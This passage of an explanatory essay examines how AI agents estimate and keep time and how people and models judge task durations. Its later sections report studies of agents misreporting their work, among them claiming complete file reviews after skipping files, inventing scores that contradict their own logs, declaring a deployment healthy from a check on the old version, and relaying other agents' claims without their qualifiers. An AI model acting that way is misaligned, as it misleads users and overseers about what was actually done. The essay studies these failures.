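Elapsed time also matters between messages. If a user asks for a share price and asks again three hours later, the agent should look it up again, but it need not do so for the radius of the Earth. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios, ranging from published regulations to stock trading. Each conversation has three versions that differ only in the time before the user's last question. For a fast-changing scenario, the gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours.

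For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already had. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. They scored each of 18 models by averaging how often it called a tool when people thought it should and how often it refrained when people thought it shouldn't. Random guessing scores 50%.

Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, as nothing in the text showed how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, no model reached 65%. Most models called tools more often in both kinds of case, so the timestamps made them more cautious without making them much better at recognising stale information. Stating the elapsed time, such as "2 minutes passed", removed the need for subtraction but raised scores by at most four percentage points.

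The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. They may have treated the number of turns as a sign of how much time had passed. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases, which suggests that they usually ignored the time rather than miscalculating it.

A general reminder to be aware of the elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially, but barely helped most other models. Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models on 50 of the scenarios using direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. All five improved greatly on the other 26 scenarios, which suggests that they learned something more general than which topics to re-check. TicToc's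 results predate the agents in AgentTime, so they do not show how often Astra or Fable would make the same mistake.

### Training a model to use a time budget

Developers have long limited how much a model writes, but the amount of text is a poor measure of how long an agent takes, because a short command can start an hour-long computation. In tests for *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running tools took 54% to 73% of the total time, depending on the model.

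Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, therefore trained a model on elapsed time itself. They started with Qwen3-8B and showed it example solutions from larger models, including ones that used a timer tool under different time budgets. They then applied reinforcement learning with this reward, where t is the time used and T is the limit:

- If the answer is late, the reward is 0.
- If it is on time but wrong, the model gets a small fixed reward.
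- If it is on time and correct, the model gets the fixed reward, a reward for accuracy, and a bonus proportional to sin(πt/2T).

The bonus grows as the model uses more of its allotted time, but using half the time already earns 71% of it and using 90% earns almost 99%, so the model gains little by running close to the limit. During training, Ma and colleagues also scaled the reported generation time to imitate faster and slower hardware. The model has to use the timer because memorising how long its answers usually take would fail when the speed changes.

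In one test, the time limit was 75% of the time the model had needed without one. The table shows how often each version of Qwen3-8B finished on time on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| Example solutions | 47% | 48% | 56% |
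| Examples, then reinforcement learning without time limits | 33% | 46% | 48% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning with time limits | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. The time-based reward added a little on two of the three tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning undid much of the gain on AIME and all of it on MATH. The fully trained model still finished late on nearly half the questions. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without this training, finished 75% of the MATH problems on time, measured against its own usual speed.

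The trained model reasoned more as the limit grew, whereas the original Qwen3 models changed little. However, the reward does not distinguish useful reasoning from padding. A model that found the correct answer early and then idled, as Astra did in its sleeping runs, would get the same bonus as one that spent the time checking. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that training on duration instructions could produce timekeeping like Astra's, but they did not test this.

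### Why good timekeeping does not give good forecasts

Astra typically missed a requested duration by a factor of 1.2, but its forecasts of its own runtime were off by a factor of 2.9. An agent asked to work for 20 minutes only needs to note the starting time, check the clock occasionally and adjust as it goes. Forecasting its runtime is harder because it requires predicting in advance how many attempts the job will take.

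Good timekeeping can hide a bad forecast. Suppose Astra estimates 20 minutes for a repair that needs five, and the user replies, "Fine, take 20 minutes." Astra will probably finish close to the 20-minute mark, and the estimate will look accurate. A log of such runs would be a poor basis for later forecasts, because it would record how long users allowed, not how long the repairs needed. Keeping to a limit is a separate task from forecasting, so an instruction not to state times, which some developers give their models, need not stop an agent from keeping to a user's limit.

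## How accurate are models about how long a person would take?

Models rank tasks roughly correctly by how long they take a person, but their estimates tend to be too long, and they understate the difference between short and long tasks. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers had, but it was clearly worse at judging how much longer one task took than another.

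Models have better training data for estimating how long a person would take than for forecasting their own runtime, because people have written a great deal about how long their work takes and some organisations record the hours. But much of what people write down is an estimate of how long a job will take. *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research*, a post on the blog Shape of Code, points out that public data on software tasks contain far more estimates than actual times. A useful record would include a description of the task, the source code at the time, how long the work took and the skills of whoever did it. The post mentions two datasets, of about 10,000 and 62,000 rows, that pair descriptions with actual times but lack the source code and the workers' skills. The post's title goes too far, since models' estimates do carry some information, but a model trained on such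 text may be better at predicting people's estimates than the time they actually take.

### A test on software tickets

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025) estimates how much time Claude saves its users, which requires estimating how long each task would have taken without it. The paper includes a check of such estimates on 1,000 tickets (entries in a task-tracking system) from open-source software projects. Each ticket had a developer's estimate and the time the work eventually took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the ticket's title and description, and had to reply with a number of hours and no explanation.

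| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Log correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation compares only the order of the estimates with the order of the actual times. The log correlation, calculated on the logarithms of both, also reflects proportions, such as whether a task with four times the estimate took about four times as long.

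Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' own. The rank correlations support this, but the log correlations do not. Squaring the log correlations shows that a straight-line fit accounts for 45% of the variation in logged times for the developers' estimates and 21% for Claude's.

The developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took, so Claude had the harder task. Their estimates may also have influenced the recorded times, since a developer who has promised four hours may stop at four or enter four in the tracking system.

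Giving Claude ten tickets with their true durations slightly lowered one correlation and slightly raised the other. Neither correlation measures whether estimates are too long or too short overall, and correcting that is the most likely benefit of examples. If all of Claude's estimates were three times too long, dividing them by three would make them far more useful but leave both correlations unchanged.

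### Why short tasks look long and long tasks look short

Claude overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones much more than the developers did. Such estimates are compressed, meaning that they span a narrower range than the actual times. Suppose four tasks take 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 hours, and a model estimates 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 hours. The estimates are in the right order, but the longest is only 8 times the shortest, while the longest task actually takes 64 times as long as the shortest.

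Some compression is sensible when information is missing, because an estimator who can't tell two tickets apart does best to give both a middling figure. On a log scale, estimates that correlate with the truth at r have the smallest average squared error when their slope against the true duration is r². A correlation of 0.46 gives a slope of 0.21, so a ticket that took ten times as long would get an estimate only 1.6 times as long, compared with 2.8 times at the developers' correlation of 0.67. Stretching such estimates to match the real range of durations would make them less accurate individually.

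Newer models showed the same pattern in early 2026. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 reference durations and asked them how long an expert would need for each task. Some tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that annotators had sorted into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The models' estimates spanned too narrow a range and separated the longer bands poorly. On Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, both models got the general order right but consistently overestimated the time. Cybench records how long the first successful competitors took, so the models may have overestimated partly because they were asked about an ordinary expert, not the fastest one.

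Liu and colleagues got better results by estimating durations from records of which models solved which tasks, rather than asking a model for them. Their method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. To convert difficulty into time, they used 170 tasks with human durations from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. On the Cybench challenges that at least one model had solved, 92% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded time.

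### Checking estimates against other estimates

There are few records of how long AI-assisted work would have taken without AI, because people rarely do the same job both ways. In February 2026, METR tried using a model to estimate those times. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. GPT-4o summarised the long ones, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed, without AI, for the parts that succeeded. METR divided these estimates by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The work appeared to go 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI, depending on the person.

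To validate the judge, METR compared its estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated times for another eight from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and usually higher. The log correlation was 0.83, which METR compares with the 0.67 and 0.46 from Anthropic's ticket test.

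That comparison favors the judge. The ticket estimates were compared with time that developers had tracked, whereas the judge's estimates were compared with 34 labels that are themselves guesses about work nobody did by hand. If engineers and models share a mistaken idea of how long a kind of task takes, their estimates will agree closely and both be wrong. Shape of Code makes the same objection to studies that score models on how well they reproduce human estimates. Correlations also tend to be higher when the tasks vary more in length, so figures from different sets of tasks are hard to compare.

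The judge's estimates were probably too long. METR asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made their day's work, and every answer was below the judge's figure. METR also points out that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise skip. One staff member would not have done 3.5 of the eight code changes without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time, so even a correct estimate of the human time would overstate what that person gained.

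The research group Epoch AI later adapted the method to 7,524 code changes in OpenAI's public Codex repository. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how long every change would take one engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the median of the three estimates. It then totaled these medians per working day for each of 41 core contributors. The share of days with a total of at least 24 hours rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

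The three models' estimates correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 on a log scale, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. This difference matters when the result depends on a threshold. If the estimates were twice as long as they should be, the days that Epoch AI counted as 24 hours or more would contain 12 hours or more of work. The upward trend is more reliable, because a constant error would affect both years. Epoch AI notes that METR's validation does not transfer directly to its own estimates, because its judges were given code changes and not full transcripts.

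Estimates also stay stable when the wording of the question changes. In Anthropic's test on 1,800 conversations, differently worded prompts produced estimates of human time that correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko replaced "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert", the estimates changed by only 3%. However, the log correlation between Claude's estimates and the tracked ticket times was only about half as high as the correlation between prompts.

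### How well people estimate

People's estimates are also poor, so a model need not be very accurate to match them. The best-known human error is the planning fallacy, the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would submit their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average, but those who finished during the study took 55. Only 30% met their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as poorly as possible.

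The predictions were still informative. Predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who predicted a later date usually finished later. In a second study, on everyday tasks, students were also overconfident in their predictions. They were on average 74% sure of finishing their academic projects on time, but did so for only 37% of them.

When Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud, about three quarters of their thoughts concerned the future, mostly their plans, and only 7% concerned past experience. In another study, the researchers had some students connect their past experiences with the new assignment before predicting how long it would take. These predictions were about as likely to be too long as too short, so the average underestimate disappeared, but the typical error was as large as before.

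People tend to overestimate how long someone else will take. In the last study, students took an average of 6.8 days to finish a computer assignment. They had predicted 5.5 days, while other students, acting as observers, predicted 8.5. A model estimating a human task is also estimating someone else's time, and it also tends to overestimate. The causes may differ, though, because the observers knew the deadline and gave it more weight than the people doing the work did.

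The students were predicting finishing dates, which depended on everything else they had to do. *Self-regulation of time* distinguishes these predictions from predictions of working time, and notes that researchers disagree about whether people mostly underestimate or overestimate. Hours on a software ticket are working time, so we can't infer directly from the planning fallacy whether developers will guess too low or too high.

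*What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) puts the average overrun for whole software projects at around 30%, little changed since the 1980s. Some of this comes from how clients choose suppliers. According to InfoQ, underestimates are common in competitive bidding, where the lowest offer is more likely to win, but in-house projects show no such tendency or even tend toward overestimates. For tasks of a few hours, Shape of Code reports that 33% of human estimates are accurate, 66% are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four.

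### Misjudging how much time AI saves

Estimating time saved is harder than estimating a duration, because it requires comparing how long a task took with how long it would have taken otherwise. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR that measured how long tasks took with and without AI. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well and estimated how long each would take under both conditions. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

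The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks with AI had actually taken 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were further off, predicting savings of 38% to 39%. Although the developers were wrong about whether AI made them faster, they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their estimates for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

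The slowdown result is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger, because some developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took.

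Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but again rely on people's own estimates, which are unreliable. METR (2026) reported in May that the median respondent to its survey believed AI had made them three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

### From task estimates to economic growth

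Anthropic used Claude's estimates to calculate a figure for the whole US economy. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated that the tasks would have taken people 1.4 hours on average without AI. It also estimated how long users had spent on them with AI, and the two estimates implied a time saving of about 80%. In one extreme case, Claude estimated that developing a school curriculum would take 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it.

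For each type of task, the gain is ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI). Anthropic weighted these gains by the share of an occupation's time spent on the task and by the occupation's share of all US wages. It assumed no gain for tasks missing from the sample, and spread the total over ten years. This gave an additional 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth per year, which would double the average rate of 1.8% since 2019. Anthropic presents this as an exercise, not a prediction.

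| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time each task takes without AI | Claude's estimate |
| Time each task takes with AI | Claude's estimate |
| Share of working time spent on each task | Claude's estimate |
| Employment and wages by occupation | US government statistics |
| Universal adoption within ten years | Assumption |

The ticket test is relevant only to the first of these inputs, and only for software. It also used a different prompt from the conversations, where Claude read a full transcript of the finished work and reasoned briefly before answering. For the time with AI, the prompt told Claude to include relevant work outside the chat, such as running code, but the transcript does not show how long that work took. Claude also had no time records for its estimates about occupations, such as that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code.

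Random errors in the two durations largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, and an error that lengthened both by the same factor would cancel out in their ratio. The serious risk is a consistent error in only one of them. With a typical saving of 81%, a task takes 5.3 times as long without AI. If the estimated times without AI were all double the true values, the true ratio would be 2.6, and the 1.8 points would shrink to about 1.05. If they were triple the true values, about 0.6 would remain. The estimates from METR's judge, a different model, differed from human estimates by about that much and were usually longer. Underestimating the time with AI by the same factors would have the same effect.

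Controlled trials are another reason to suspect that the estimated savings are too high. Anthropic cites trials that measured savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one that found a loss, though these trials tested earlier models.

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations and allowed for tasks Claude fails. The gain fell to 1.2 points, or to 1.0 for requests sent through developers' own programs. The success rates were again Claude's estimates. If the slowest tasks in a job also hold up the rest, the gain falls to between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

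The result depends just as much on the cutoff for rare tasks. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, and chose that threshold because it reproduced the earlier figure of 1.8 points. With a minimum of 15 appearances, the same method gives about 5 points a year.

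## Why is a confident number hard to check?

Readers usually get a figure without the record behind it, and often no such record exists. A time estimate can't be checked if nobody does the work, and if somebody does, the estimate may influence how long it takes. A stated probability such as 90% is compatible with any single outcome. Asking the same model again, or a different one, usually produces another figure with the same weakness. In experiments, people were only slightly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

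### Invented measurements look like real ones

ChatGPT's voice mode gave Husk a mile time to the second without having timed anything. Text models also claim to have done things they have not done. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce found this behaviour in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites Transluce's investigation and measures how often newer agents misdescribe their own work.

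In one study, twelve models were asked to review folders of files, for example to audit a billing service for security problems, and each final report was compared with the transcript. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 28% it did not mention the skipped files. Claude Opus 5 disclosed them at the highest rate, in 25 of 61 incomplete runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 3 of 78.

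Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The rates are probably higher than in everyday use, since the researchers made the folders large and scattered the evidence across files. They did this partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour.

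In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

Wrong numbers seem to account for few of the claims that agents retract or correct after a user objects. In a separate set of 339 such claims, only 11 misreported a quantity, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved. In one of the 11, an agent reported that the number of pending to-do items had risen from 6 to 14, when the folder contained 10. A wrong count enters such a set only if a user notices it, and few users count files, so the true share of wrong numbers could be much higher.

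Checking logs sometimes reveals an invented figure that nobody would have questioned. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its own development record contained scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. In that part of the test, the records contradicted nine reports of completed work and none of the 21 reports of partial work or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success.

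### Nobody may ever learn the true value

The blog post *Coding agents sense of time* gives a typical example, in which Claude Code plans a feature in three phases, estimates a total of "3-4 weeks", and then finishes in eleven minutes. The estimate was far too high as a forecast of the agent's own work, but it may have been meant for a human team. In that case, the eleven minutes don't test it, and nobody will rebuild the feature by hand to check.

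A user might still divide the estimate by the time the agent took. At 40 hours a week, three to four weeks is 650 to 870 times as long as eleven minutes. That looks like a measured gain in speed, but the estimate has no more basis than it had before the agent started.

The estimates for rebuilding LuaJIT have the same problem. Fable estimated that a skilled human would need 240,000 minutes, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko got almost the same answer, 250,000 minutes, from GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this agreement, neither figure can be checked unless a programmer has been timed doing the same job.

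Sometimes a user can see the outcome but still can't tell whether the claim was correct. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that blamed silent audio on one particular function, stating as fact that its output carried no sound. Bypassing a larger part of the audio system, including that function, later solved the problem. That fit the agent's diagnosis, but the fault could equally have been in another component that was bypassed. If the agent had said it was 90% sure, a user tracking its accuracy would probably have counted the claim as correct.

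### An estimate can change the work it describes

An agent's runtime is easy to measure, but it may depend on the estimate. When asked to take a set amount of time, some agents sleep until it is up, and others find something to do. Asked to spend 75 seconds on one science question, Fable 5.1 had its answer after about 20 seconds and then kept checking the clock until the time had passed. If the 75 seconds had been a forecast that the agent was trying to match, the forecast would have looked accurate.

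Ofengenden and Andriushchenko avoided this by using separate sessions, but they did not establish how strongly an agent's own forecast affects its runtime. Their early studies used both shared and separate sessions, but with different models, so the effect of the forecast can't be separated from differences between the models. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks and ask for a forecast beforehand in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

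People can make an estimate come true by planning around it. A manager who hears "three weeks" may reserve three weeks, and the team may use all of them. The project record will then show a real duration of three weeks, which may become evidence for later estimates.

### One outcome cannot refute a probability

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a certain line causes a crash, and it turns out to be wrong. A perfectly calibrated agent is wrong on about one in ten such claims, so this error doesn't show that 90% was too high. A single error could show that the confidence was too high only if the agent had claimed absolute certainty.

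A single outcome still provides some evidence. An agent that is right 70% of the time makes wrong claims three times as often as one that is right 90% of the time (30% against 10%), so a wrong claim favours the lower rate by three to one. A correct claim favours the higher rate by only 90 to 70, or about 1.3 to one. Users mostly see correct claims, so their evidence accumulates slowly.

To work out how many outcomes are enough, let p₀ be the claimed rate and p₁ the true, lower rate. A common standard is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. This means that the test wrongly rejects an accurate claim of 90% at most 5% of the time, and catches the exaggerated one 80% of the time. The approximate number of outcomes is then

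n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a claimed 90% and a true 70%, the top of the fraction is 0.879 and the bottom is 0.2, which gives 19.3.

| True rate behind a claimed 90% | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 20 |
| 80% | about 70 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 88% | about 1,500 |

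With 20 outcomes, the rule is to reject the claimed 90% if 15 or fewer prove right. An agent that is right 90% of the time would be wrongly rejected in about 4% of such series. An agent that is right 70% of the time would be rejected in 76% of them, slightly less than the intended 80% because the formula is an approximation.

A user who gets one such claim a week would need about five months to collect 20 outcomes and nearly five years to collect 250. By then, the developer would have replaced the model several times. The formula also assumes the outcomes are independent. Ten claims about the same misunderstood program may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one claim. Developers can pool outcomes from many users and tasks, so they can test a model's stated confidence far more easily than a single user can.

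### Asking again, or asking another model

A model asked the same question twice in one conversation has its first answer in context, so repeating that answer doesn't confirm it. A fresh conversation removes that influence, but the model keeps the habits it learned in training. When Anthropic tested model estimates of how long tasks take people, differently worded prompts gave estimates that agreed closely with each other but much less closely with recorded times.

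A different model may seem more independent, but statistics limit how much it can add. If k estimates have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging estimates from three models reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. With that correlation, averaging a hundred models would reduce it by only 5%. Models that learned from much the same text may well share errors, but nobody can calculate the correlation for a quantity whose true value is unknown.

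Agents that can read each other's messages are even less independent. The research initiative AI Digest runs the AI Village, in which agents share a goal and communicate through a group chat. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the Village has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours.

When timestamps were present, the Village agents reported durations accurately. But across 6,070 pauses in which an agent had chosen to wait, the typical gap between estimate and reality more than doubled. To a user reading the chat, the three agents that agreed on more than 80 minutes of work would have seemed to reach that figure independently, but two of them had probably taken it from the first.

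Claims can also lose their qualifications when one model passes them to another. In the audio case, the agent had delegated the diagnosis and been told only that the function might be at fault, but its final report left out the "might". In its Opus 5 documentation, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested how such relaying affects readers. Participants read a cautious text and an assertive text about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after a long chain of models had relayed it. The models had made the cautious language more assertive. Readers rated their trust in the original texts between 3 and 4, and their ratings were about 0.7 points higher for one relayed text and 1.2 points higher for the other. Participants did not become more willing to use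 sweeteners, so a more authoritative tone doesn't necessarily change what people do.

A second model is more useful if it can examine the logs. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the logs of their work. It found 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them, and 87% when it had to compare each claim with the log, guided by a list of typical errors. With the guided comparison, 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. In one case, it noticed that a feature described as "infinite scroll" actually had a "Load more" button. This check depends on the log, so it cannot test an estimate of how long a human would have taken.

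### How readers judge precise and confident answers

People tend to treat precision as a sign of knowledge. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer. Participants judged people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" to be more confident than those who gave answers like "2,600 miles". In a price-guessing game, 163 participants saw suggestions such as $60 or $63 and chose whose advice they wanted in later rounds. They preferred people who gave more precise prices. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* notes that these are judgements of confidence, not of actual expertise.

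When a person gives an estimate, it makes sense to treat precision as a sign of accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates also tended to be more accurate, and that precision revealed something about their confidence beyond what they stated. However, *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that precision may not add credibility if it seems unwarranted. Few people would believe a forecast that a kitchen renovation will take 31 days and 4 hours, but a mile time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds is believable because a person who gives one has normally timed the run.

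Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people judge a model's answers. They showed 301 participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

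The score for both was how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and always giving the correct answer the higher probability scores 1.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

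The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information that their ordinary explanations left out. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The study's design may account for some of this, because the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only about half of the selected questions right, fewer than a participant used to a better success rate would expect.

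Longer explanations increased participants' confidence without helping them separate right answers from wrong ones. Wording that expressed doubt lowered their confidence, as it should. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging whether the answers were right. Their own answers to the questions still did not improve. They could tell that the model was probably wrong but lacked the knowledge to correct it.

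These models are old, but a newer study suggests that the difficulty comes partly from the readers' situation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five hard reasoning questions with an assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

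| | Assistant always right | Assistant always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | persuaded people 67% of the time | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two assistants when participants got no feedback. With feedback, participants learned quickly, mainly by losing trust in the bad assistant, since they had trusted it from the start. In the experiment that compared advisers, participants followed models 83% of the time and other people 65%.

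The questions were deliberately hard and the assistants were instructed to persuade, so the results exaggerate the problem compared with ordinary use. Jones and colleagues cite more encouraging studies, in which people learned to discount a poor human adviser without any feedback, for instance because the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. A programmer who knows a job well might likewise dismiss an absurd time estimate. In some experiments people have also trusted computers too little, so they don't always trust them too much. But someone who asks a model for an estimate often has no good guess of their own, and often never learns how accurate the estimate was.

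### What makes a figure checkable

A figure becomes checkable when the reader has something to compare it with.

| What comes with the figure | How to check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A named source | Open it and look for the figure | The source may only be repeating an estimate |
| A logged measurement | Read the entry in the log | The entry may describe a different job or version |
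| Shown arithmetic | Repeat it and question every input | The inputs may have no basis |
| A range with a probability | Write it down and compare it with the outcome | A single outcome settles little |

A named source helps readers check a number only if they open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no further. The published statistics imply that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than those with valid ones, so what was cited had some effect on their trust.

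A log is stronger evidence, but the reader has to check what it measured. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version. Another agent ran a code-checking program, kept only the output line with the number of files checked (236) and the time taken (144 milliseconds), and reported "All clean". Both numbers were grounded, but they did not show whether the code had errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

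When a model shows its arithmetic, a reader can find the weak input, such as the unsupported figure of 12 days in the $7,200 website estimate. If the model gives the daily rate and the number of days separately, the reader can replace either with a figure from their own records.

A forecast is most useful as a range with a probability, such as "80% sure that this will take 10 to 40 minutes". The user should record it before the work starts and keep it out of the session that does the work, so that the agent cannot aim for it. Scoring rules can then measure the quality of a series of such forecasts against their outcomes.

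Stating uncertainty need not damage trust in the source. *Paper summary the effects of communicating uncertainty* describes surveys in which van der Bles and colleagues showed people statistics, such as the number of unemployed in the UK, with or without a statement of uncertainty. In one, a field experiment, BBC News ran three versions of an article and 1,700 readers responded. Across this research, verbal statements of uncertainty lowered trust in the numbers but not in the people who supplied them.

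Checking also takes time. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a disputed claim took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, and one case in ten took more than half an hour. Some of that time was spent repairing the work. For the to-do items, the user only had to ask how 6 had become 14, and the agent listed the folder and counted ten.

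## How does training push models towards specific figures?

Pretraining teaches a model what kind of detail belongs in a sentence, such as a date after "was born on", even when the model has no way to determine the correct one. Later training can reduce the resulting errors, but most widely used tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher on average. The evidence comes mainly from factual questions and mathematics, so applying it to time estimates takes some inference.

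### Rare facts and pretraining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Birthdays are hard for a language model because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from general regularities, but it can't infer a birthday that its training text never mentions. If it has to name a date anyway, it will be right about once in 365 attempts.

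Kalai and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on errors, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They first show that a model that can't recognise valid statements can't reliably produce them either. Any language model can serve as a judge of statements if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Suppose the model judges an even mix of valid and false statements and gets a share m of them wrong. Then

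error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is how often the model's own statements are false, |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is small. If a birthday never appeared in training, the model can't tell the right date from the others, and m is large.

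The next step is to estimate how many birthdays never appeared. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample indicates how likely the next item is to be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday the model never saw. With N training statements and a share s that occur only once, the bound for birthdays is

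error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

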